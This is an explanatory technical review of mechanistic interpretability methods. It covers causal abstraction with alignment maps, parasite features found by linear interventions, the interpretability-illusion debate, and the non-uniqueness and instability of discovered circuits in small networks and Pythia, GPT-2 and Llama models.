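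One algorithm works out "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether either holds. A rival works out q and "p or r", then checks whether both hold. Neither is a coarser version of the other. The experimenters trained one network so that groups of neurons in its second layer responded to interventions exactly as the first algorithm's variables should, and trained another network in the same way on the rival. They then tested each network for both algorithms, with these approximate scores:

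| Network trained to compute | Algorithm tested | IIA with rotation | IIA with reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | the same | 1 | close to 1 |
| "p and q", "q and r" | q, "p or r" | 0.75 | close to 1 |
| q, "p or r" | the same | 1 | 1 |
| q, "p or r" | "p and q", "q and r" | 0.65 | 1 |

Rotations identify the right algorithm in both networks. When the alignment maps are reversible networks, the wrong algorithm scores almost as well as the right one, even on interventions that weren't used to fit the map, which makes this the most worrying of the experiments. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. That is true for the algorithm that stayed near 50 per cent, but not for the wrong algorithms in this experiment.

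### Networks that can't do the task

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested networks with random weights. On the hierarchical equality task, the most flexible maps gave the gate circuit an IIA above 80 per cent on these networks. With no alignment, the score would be about 50 per cent.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They gave Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters sentences to complete, like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm they tested uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name. Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent on all four models before training, when their weights were random. The two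 smaller models scored lower after training.

A network can match an algorithm under most interventions even when its ordinary answers are all wrong. Suppose that the network in the example with sixteen inputs gets all sixteen wrong. Only 16 of the 256 pairs of coordinates depend on the network's own answers, because only those have the same input as base and source. We can still choose suitable hidden states for the other 240, so the IIA is 94 per cent. This requires only that the hidden states distinguish the inputs and that the later layers can produce both answers, and a random network often meets both conditions. When an experimenter picks the base and source sentences at random, they are almost never the same, so the network's own mistakes hardly affect the score.

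Researchers can catch this failure by checking that the network does the task before they interpret it. But the check doesn't help them choose between rival algorithms for a network that works.

The results for random networks also weren't perfectly reliable. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model, one run never learned the task, and in another they couldn't find a good map. They suspect their search was at fault there, since they had little computing power to tune it.

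### Accuracy against complexity

Every algorithm passes if we allow complicated maps, but if we allow only simple ones, we may miss variables that a network uses but stores in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score.

Researchers who use probes had much the same argument some years earlier. A powerful enough probe can memorise almost any property of the input, so its success may reflect the probe more than the hidden state. Researchers proposed several ways to address this, but none settled the matter. Some suggested measuring how well the probe learns arbitrary labels, to check for memorisation. Others plotted the probe's accuracy against its complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help.

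Comparing maps of different complexity reveals an effect of training that a single score would not show. The largest Pythia model begins to solve the names task at about training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including the start. One-layer and two-layer versions reached a perfect score only later, and the scores of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy. So training seems to change how complicated a map the algorithm needs, even though some map works throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the simpler maps, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument.

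The problem is difficult partly because complexity has no neutral measure. Counting the layers of a reversible network is convenient, but a different kind of network might need many layers for a map that a reversible network computes in two. The curve can show that one algorithm needs a simpler map than another by a given measure, but it doesn't determine how complex a map we should allow.

### Accepting the theorem

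Geiger, Harding and Icard keep their definition of implementation and accept that, with no limit on the maps, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. They reason from the view that causal explanation is about control. Given the map, we can set any variable of the algorithm, leave the others alone, and get the output that the algorithm predicts. If we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one time, they find it "hard to imagine how we could demand more".

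They then distinguish between showing that a network implements an algorithm and giving a good explanation of the network. People nearly always want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and most true claims that a network implements some algorithm are useless for this. The acceptable maps would then depend on what we want to explain, and might differ between brains and artificial networks, or from task to task.

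This is consistent, but it loses most of what researchers mean when they say that a network implements an algorithm. They mean something that would be false of other networks that do the same task. On the permissive definition, the statement adds almost nothing to "the network solves the task and is big enough". The control is also less impressive than it sounds. In the example with sixteen inputs, we can make the network answer "false" because we already know a hidden state that leads to "false". We could do that without any algorithm, and we use the algorithm only to decide when to do it.

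Researchers could limit the algorithms instead of the maps. The poster *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes alignment maps as "almost unconstrained" and proposes taking hypotheses from linguistic theory, such as rules of vowel harmony. This would shorten the list of algorithms to test and stop researchers from inventing one to suit their data. But linguists often have several theories of the same pattern, and the theorem implies that all of them would pass.

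### Maps that work on new inputs

The proof guarantees only that a map exists, so we could also require that it can be learned from a limited number of examples and that it works on others. One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. In their main test with Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to fit the map. When they used different names for fitting and testing, they could no longer find a good map for the random network. The trained network still scored 100 per cent with a reversible network as the map, and fairly high with a rotation.

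This is good evidence that the perfect scores on random networks depended on particular names. But new examples alone aren't enough. The tests on hierarchical equality and on the three pairs of objects also used new inputs, and flexible maps still did well there on random networks and on the wrong algorithm. New inputs helped with Pythia because they differed from the old ones in a way that mattered, and we have no general rule for choosing such differences. The Pythia experiment also compared a trained network with a random one. No similar experiment has shown that new names, or anything like them, would distinguish between two rival algorithms in a single trained network.

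Restricting the inputs can mislead us even when the map is trivial. The blog post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, of which only the first affects the output. If we test the model only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), a description in which the second input determines the output passes every test, but it fails on (1, 0).

### Allowing only linear maps

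The most common response in practice is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to locate an algorithm's variables in a network, describes the standard method as learning a rotation at a chosen layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* notes that the other popular tools also produce linear features, whose values we get by projecting the hidden state onto a line. Sun and Toneva define a representation more strictly, allowing only linear maps that do not stretch any vector.

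The proof doesn't work for linear maps because it relies on choosing a separate hidden state for every mixture of base and source. With a rotation, the new hidden state is always the base's, with its components along the swapped directions replaced by the source's. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has only 120 adjustable numbers, too few to fit a million interventions individually.

To be justified, though, a restriction needs to match how networks store information, not just avoid the theorem. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store it in linear subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts in the space of hidden states. One reason to expect this is that later layers can easily use whatever is stored along a direction by taking weighted sums. Geiger, Harding and Icard also list many variables found with linear maps, in tasks such as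 arithmetic, sentiment analysis, recalling facts and processing syntax. These successes show that linear storage is common, but not that it is universal, because a search with linear maps can only find linear storage.

The evidence on the other side is mixed:

- The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as the size of a vector are a clear counterexample, but researchers trained them on an artificial task.
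- A model trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to store the board in a non-linear way. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear encoding by labelling the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. So whether an encoding is linear can depend on which variable we look for.
- Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle isn't a line, but it lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane. Some researchers therefore count these as linear features with more than one dimension.
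- Non-linear probes recover the structure of sentences better than linear ones do. This shows what information the hidden state contains, but not that the model uses it in that form.

Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that nobody has yet found a non-linearly encoded variable that affects the output of a pretrained large language model. Both claims can be true because Geiger, Harding and Icard set a higher standard of proof and count circular encodings as linear.

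Using interventions to find out whether networks store information linearly is also circular, because their success depends on which maps we allow, and we chose those maps by assuming an answer. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage. That seems the best policy for now, because rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks where the experimenters already knew it. But two small networks are weak evidence for a general rule, and in *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a hypothetical language model in which a direction at 45 degrees to two unrelated ones appears to make the gender of a noun control whether the verb is singular or plural.

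## Linear maps that pass the test and still mislead

The model in that example is an ordinary language model with one extra neuron. Sutter and colleagues start with a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and assume that one direction at some layer controls the verb, where, say, a negative value leads to "is" and a positive value to "are". They then add a neuron to the same layer, with an activation of −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it never changes the model's output.

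We can write the relevant part of the hidden state as a pair (gender, number). "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), since both subjects are singular. A rotation gives a new coordinate at 45 degrees to both. If the man is the base and the woman is the source, swapping only this coordinate changes the hidden state to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". If we reverse their roles, the hidden state becomes (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is". Both results fit an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the model follows no such rule. The swap turns part of the difference in gender into a change in number.

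Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. In one way it is more troubling than their theorem about unrestricted maps, because most researchers consider rotations the safe choice.

### Discriminative and steering directions

An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it joins a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. Every input with the property has a value above a threshold δ_disc along the direction, and every other input has a value below −δ_disc. A steering direction controls the output. The network gives one output when the value along this direction is above a threshold δ_steer, and the other when it is below −δ_steer. A discriminative direction may have no effect on the output, and a steering direction may have much the same value on every input.

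According to the theorem, if a layer has two such directions that aren't parallel, some invertible linear map makes the property appear to control the output, provided that

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2·δ_disc)

where

- ε_gap is the distance from a steering threshold to the nearest hidden state
- ε_spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class
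- ε_max is the furthest that any hidden state extends along the steering direction.

In words, the hidden states must keep well clear of the steering thresholds, and each class must form a tight cluster.

The reason is that swapping one coordinate takes the difference between the source and the base along one direction and adds that multiple of some vector to the base. With a rotation, the vector has to point along the direction we measured, but other linear maps let us measure along the discriminative direction and move mostly along the steering direction. Let k be how far the hidden state moves along the steering direction per unit of measured difference. Two inputs from different classes differ by more than 2·δ_disc, and a move of ε_max + δ_steer is enough to take any hidden state past the threshold, so k has to be at least (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2·δ_disc). Two inputs from the same class differ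 by at most ε_spread, and the output stays the same if the move is less than ε_gap, so k has to be below ε_gap/ε_spread. The condition ensures that some k satisfies both limits.

For example, suppose the gender values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, with δ_disc = 0.8. Suppose also that the number values lie between −3 and −2, and the steering thresholds are −1 and 1. Then k can be anything from 2.5 to just under 5. A rotation can't achieve this, because using two perpendicular directions limits k to at most ½. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the two classes to lie much further apart, with δ_disc greater than ε_max + δ_steer.

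The theorem also requires the algorithm to solve the network's task, a condition that Sutter and colleagues don't list. A swap between two inputs of the same class doesn't change the network's output, so the result matches the algorithm's answer only if the network's ordinary output already did. If both subjects are feminine, the invented rule predicts "are", but the model still continues with "is". With the invented rule, the map reproduces only the effect of changing the gender.

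### An invented rule and a carried digit

To test whether real models contain suitable directions, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that are slightly more general than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. The intervention swaps one of these two coordinates.

Their first task used the invented rule in Pythia-1B. All subjects were singular, and they searched for a coordinate that would make the verb singular for masculine subjects and plural for feminine ones. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the richer maps had a strong effect on new sentences at many layers, while rotations worked less consistently. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best richer map made the intended verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other, compared with 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached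 about 12 times, which suggests that rotations can also find parasite features in practice.

This rule is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would propose it as an explanation of a language model. The second task was more realistic. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it uses the method children learn, with a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, then replacing the base's value of this variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but searches using the richer maps found one that passed the test, with the best results at layer 20.

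Sutter and colleagues then moved prompts to every part of the plane formed by the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In the addition task, prompts with a carry are separated from those without one along one diagonal. Along the other diagonal, moving a prompt into one region adds 10 to the answer, and moving it into the opposite region subtracts 10. Before they are moved, both kinds of prompt lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The plot for the invented rule looks much the same. For ordinary number agreement in Pythia, however, prompts with singular subjects already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

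Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign of a parasite feature. The angle is weak evidence, because a linear map that stretches the plane can change it. The position of the prompts relative to the output regions is better evidence, because it is the same in any coordinates. Swapping both coordinates moves a prompt without a carry to where the prompts with a carry lie and leaves the answer unchanged, while swapping only one changes the answer by 10. We wouldn't expect a genuine carry variable to behave like this.

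They also removed the two-dimensional subspace by setting both coordinates to zero. If Llama needed it for addition, accuracy should have fallen:

| Hidden state at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| intact | 99.1% |
| without the subspace found by the map | 98.8% |
| without a random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The subspace is at most slightly more important than a random one. But a small drop doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information that was there. Later layers can compensate for missing information, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may also keep a second copy elsewhere.

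Removal can also mislead in the opposite way. In the model with the extra gender neuron, removing the 45-degree direction changes the man's hidden state from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.25, 0.25), which makes the verb plural. The direction would seem necessary for grammar, but only because half of it is the ordinary number direction.

### The earlier dispute

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem in 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

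- h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x
- output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Only h3 carries information from the input to the output. h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h2 could affect the output but is dormant. Suppose x is 1, and we replace the hidden state's component along the direction h1 + h2 with its value from a run where x is 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5, the same as if we had swapped h3.

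They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task with sentences about John and Mary. They looked at an MLP layer, a part of a transformer that processes each token position separately. This one has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so later layers ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations. Distributed alignment search found a direction there that seemed to record which name came first. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Without the part that later layers ignore, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent, and swapping the entire layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. They concluded that the swap had created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A direction in the model's main hidden state passed similar checks, with reductions of 140.7 per cent before and 127.5 per cent after they removed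 the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. (Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped devise distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that earlier layers determine the directions in which hidden states vary, and nothing keeps this variation out of the dimensions that later layers ignore. So even a direction that faithfully tracks a variable will usually lie partly in those dimensions.

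This seems right, but their proof with the three-unit network is less convincing. They take h3, which both sides accept as the good direction, and remove the part that doesn't affect the output. This leaves the short vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would also count as an illusion. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the apparent illusion even larger. But the sum of h1 and h2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

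Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the difference between the two directions depends on the choice of coordinates. The three hidden units can be rotated so that the sum of h1 and h2 plays the role of h3, while one of the other two new coordinates is disconnected and the other is dormant. They answer that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, that seem to do different jobs. This is a reason to prefer some coordinates only if one accepts those components as the right units of explanation.

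The two sides also disagreed about the results. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one can matter even if swapping it alone doesn't change the answer. Someone who looked only at IIA would not have been misled here. The carry variable is a harder case because it also passed on accuracy.

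Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, produced hidden states unlike the network's natural ones. For example, if the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius r, swapping one coordinate between two points on its edge can give a point outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Something similar happens with almost any shape other than a box lined up with the coordinates.

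Many of these states are harmless because what is unusual about them doesn't affect later layers. Others activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In one small network, adding the average difference between two classes to a hidden state changes the classification only by activating a neuron that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A hidden pathway matters if we claim to have found the network's own mechanism, but not if we claim only that we can control the output. They can train interventions to stay closer to natural states, but they have no general way to identify which unnatural states are harmful.

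To test ways of detecting interventions that succeed through a hidden pathway, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which successes depended on one. Distance from natural hidden states failed as a warning sign. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. A better test limits the activations of later neurons to their range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1 when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their normal range. It did much worse when only the combination of activations was unusual.

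Distributed alignment search readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes relied mainly on that pathway. The results from unmodified models are somewhat reassuring about ordinary practice. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions showed signs of a hidden pathway, although the check misses nearly all pathways that keep each neuron within its range.

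Liu and Chen's test cannot rule out parasite features. After the swap in the model with the extra neuron, the number direction has a value of 0.5, as it might for a plural subject. The later layers then work as they usually do before the model writes "are". No hidden pathway is active, so the test detects nothing. Any problem with the gender feature is in its link to the number direction.

### When two directions are unrelated

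Sutter and colleagues argue that joining two causally unrelated directions is inherently unfaithful, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. This position avoids the dispute over ignored dimensions, but it requires a definition of "unrelated". They admit the term is hard to define, and offer two conditions they think are generally sufficient.

One condition, based on the training data, is that a competent model should process unrelated variables separately, such as gender and verb number in English. But this assumes that we know the right algorithm and that the model uses it, which is what we wanted to find out. A model trained on text where feminine subjects were mostly plural might really use gender to choose verbs. The condition also doesn't help with addition, because a carry changes the tens digit.

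The other condition is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change the output where moving along the steering direction does. We can test this without knowing the algorithm. If we change only the gender neuron, for example, the verb stays the same. But changing "only" gender involves a choice, because the gender value goes from −1 to 1 whether we change that neuron alone or increase the number value at the same time. We prefer the first change because we know how the neuron got there. If every invertible linear map is acceptable, though, neither change is more basic than the other.

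Natural inputs are a better guide because we can see how the hidden state changes when only the gender changes. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the gender neuron but not the number value. If swapping that whole difference has no effect on the verb, but swapping part of it does, the map has probably created the effect. Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the whole MLP layer uses this test, as does the swap of both coordinates in the addition task. The test can still fail if a model uses two variables whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common, but can't rule it out in any particular case.

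One can also weaken a claim without defining "unrelated", by showing that the search succeeds just as well for claims that nobody believes. Sutter and colleagues searched Llama for a variable that adds or subtracts 7 when the carry changes, and did the same for every other number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition works like this, but every search succeeded with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. They also found a coordinate that made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the review's sentiment positive or negative. The success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that Llama carries a one. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form that these maps can't isolate.

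## Several circuits and algorithms that fit one network

The searches in Llama could find a variable for every number from 1 to 9 because there were so many linear maps to choose from. But researchers also find rival explanations when they learn no map and assign each variable to whole neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer could list thousands of candidate explanations and test each one.

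### What we ask of a circuit

A circuit should reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain, leave out nothing that the behaviour needs, and include nothing idle. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use four standard measures of this. They let the circuit's edges (its connections between components) carry their normal activations. Every other edge carries activations from a corrupted input, which lacks the information that the task depends on. They then measure:

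- faithfulness: how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, averaged over inputs
- sufficiency: the share of inputs that the circuit answers correctly
- necessity: the share that the model still answers correctly when only the circuit's edges are corrupted, which should be near zero
- minimality: the circuit's share of all the model's edges, which should be small.

The demands that a circuit reproduce the behaviour, be necessary for it and be minimal can conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two neurons, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Neuron A alone reproduces the behaviour and is minimal, but it isn't necessary, because B still produces the right output when A is deleted. The circuit containing both neurons is necessary but not minimal, because either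 neuron would be enough, so no circuit meets all three demands. Requiring minimality also doesn't settle whether the circuit is A alone or B alone, since the two neurons do the same thing.

Méloux and colleagues use a simpler measure. They delete everything outside the circuit, run what is left as a network of its own, and calculate

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree ÷ inputs tried)

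A circuit with an error of zero is perfect. This only tells us where the computation happens. To say what the circuit computes, we also need a mapping to an algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues require this mapping to be consistent. For each variable, this diagram has to commute, meaning that both routes from the bottom left to the top right give the same value:

```
values of the      -- algorithm -->   value of
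earlier variables                     this variable
       ^                                  ^
       | mapping                          | mapping
       |                                  |
activations of     --- network --->   activations of
earlier neurons                       this neuron
```

This is the homomorphism condition again, applied to one step of the computation at a time.

Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, or they can propose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that match its variables, usually by measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). These correspond to the two approaches that Sharkey and colleagues distinguish.

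### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tried both ways on a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The search that started with circuits found 85 perfect ones. Each circuit was then interpreted layer by layer, using every threshold that could divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s and every logic gate that would fit the result. Even excluding interpretations that merely swap 0 and 1, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

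A search that started with algorithms tested only two candidates, trying every possible assignment of their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. It found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

They then trained many networks of this size on simple logic gates, some with exact inputs of 0 and 1 and some with slightly noisy ones. Each network had, on average:

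| | Exact inputs | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Algorithms that fit perfectly | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Locations per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 |

The true numbers of circuits and interpretations are higher, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. Noise reduced the number of circuits but greatly increased the number of ways to interpret each one. It made no clear difference to the number of algorithms or locations.

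Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training a network on several gates at once instead reduced the number of explanations, which fell as the number of gates rose to four and then levelled off. We would expect this if many of the explanations depend on spare capacity, since computing more gates leaves less of it. Training for longer reduced the number only a little. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had more than one explanation.

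### Two interpretations of one circuit

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. It uses two neurons in the first hidden layer, u1 and u2, and two in the second, v1 and v2. Here are two of the interpretations, where A and B are now the inputs. (NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both are 0.)

| Neuron | One interpretation | Its rival |
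|---|---|---|
| u1 | A NAND B | A NAND B |
| u2 | A NOR B | A NOR B |
| v1 | 0 if u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, otherwise 1 | NOT u1 |
| v2 | u1 OR u2 | u1 AND NOT u2 |
| output | NOT v1 | v2 |

Both give the right answer on every input:

| A, B | u1, u2 | v1, v2 in the first | v1, v2 in the rival | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

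The two interpretations disagree about v1 and v2 only when both inputs are 0. On that input, each neuron's activation lies between its values on the other inputs. The first interpretation counts v1 as 1 when its activation is above 0.151, while the rival interpretation uses a threshold of 0.397. For v2, the thresholds are 0.777 and 0.987. So far, choosing between the interpretations looks as arbitrary as choosing between two sets of height thresholds.

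But the two interpretations also differ on which neuron determines the output. The output depends only on v1 in the first interpretation and only on v2 in the rival. We can test this by running the circuit on (0, 1) and replacing the activation of v2 with its value from (1, 1). The output should stay at 1 if the first interpretation is right and fall to 0 if the rival is right. Both would be wrong if the output were 1 only when v2 is high and v1 is low. The right gate would then be "v2 AND NOT v1", which appears in other interpretations on the list.

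The search couldn't settle this because it checked each gate only on combinations of values that occur on ordinary inputs. This also inflates the numbers, since the 24 interpretations contain only six ways of reading 0s and 1s off the neurons, each in four versions that agree on every input. In one version of the first interpretation, v2 is u1 instead of "u1 OR u2". These gates differ only if u1 is 0 and u2 is 1, which no input can cause because A and B would each have to be both 1 and 0. Intervening on u2 could produce that combination and distinguish the two gates.

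Starting from algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network, and four of them fitted perfectly. Two of these are:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The second formula is the first with the labels of its two intermediate variables swapped, and it assigns the variables to the same neurons. The other two formulas are also a relabelled pair. They compute XOR in the same way and then combine the result with "A OR B", which doesn't change it. So all four describe roughly the same method, which is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The only substantial ambiguity left is location, because each formula fitted in two or four different places.

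### Incompatible or merely different

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same strategy but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition is too broad, because it counts even the two relabelled formulas as incompatible. A more useful test is whether the two explanations lead to different predictions about some experiment on the network.

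In the network with two identical neurons, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true, because a network with redundant parts contains several circuits that can each produce the output. The two claims conflict only if someone adds that A is *the* circuit and B plays no part, which a single intervention refutes. If the input is 0 and we set B to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the effect of every such intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that testing more kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly.

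Results like the 45,500 interpretations would show that there is no fact about how the network computes XOR only if the criterion already took into account every fact that matters. Circuit error measures only outputs, and the consistency search covered only ordinary runs. The choice between v1 and v2 shows that some of the explanations that pass these tests make opposite predictions about a quick experiment. Running that experiment on the network can therefore decide between explanations that the criterion can't distinguish.

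The results for algorithms are harder to dismiss, because that search did use interventions. Some of the competing algorithms differ only in their labels, and others may be coarser versions of one another. Méloux and colleagues don't report how many would remain if we counted such variants as one explanation. They seem to have shown that the usual criteria are too weak, but their raw counts probably greatly overstate the number of real alternatives.

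### Larger networks

An XOR network with three neurons per layer is larger than its task requires, so it may be a poor guide to networks that people use. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They also trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by several layers of three. The small layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, each of which forms a circuit for the whole task when joined to the rest of the network. Although this network is larger, they could enumerate circuits only in the small layers, which resemble their toy examples.

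Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence from real language models, five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a series of words correctly when it appeared a second time. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. An automatic method extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in total.

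The overlap between two circuits was the number of edges they shared divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Circuits for words in the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest, where circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less. The circuits for rare words therefore seemed to differ from those for common words.

These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Edges found in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they ran them on small transformers they had trained to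 follow two different rules, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

In this case, most of the rival circuits seem merely different. The extraction method removes edges one at a time, and when several routes carry the same information, small details determine which it keeps. Evaluations can hide this because many researchers let every component in a circuit keep all its outgoing connections, including those the method removed. This shortcut can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

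### Stability across samples and settings

Even if a network has only one circuit for a task, researchers may find a different one each time they look, because they work with a limited set of examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws examples at random with repetition, to make 100 new versions of the standard dataset for each of three tasks, including the one with John and Mary. They then searched for a circuit with each resampled dataset in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

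The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It ranged from 1.00, for GPT-2 Small matching verbs to their subjects, to 0.33, for one of the Llama models choosing a later year than the one in the prompt. With newly generated or paraphrased examples, the average was about 0.8. The method's settings could matter even more. On the year task, one choice of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. A tentative proposed standard is to call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

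Part of the variation comes from the networks themselves. The exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small varied between inputs by about half its average size, and the faster approximations that researchers normally use added noise. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a model may also process examples of what we consider one task through different mechanisms, which standard methods can merge into a single circuit. If so, the circuit will change with the mixture of examples, and sorting the examples before the search should reduce this variation.

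Méloux, Portet and Peyrard stress that instability and a lack of uniqueness are separate problems. Unstable results may come from too few examples or a poor approximation, both of which we can improve. Some of their circuits were also bad explanations. On the task with John and Mary, the circuits from resampled data in the Llama models gave a different answer from the full model about two thirds of the time. Disagreement among such circuits is weak evidence of how many good ones exist. A stable result doesn't show that a circuit is unique, either. In the network with two identical neurons, a method that always tries deleting A first will always return B, with a perfect overlap of 1.

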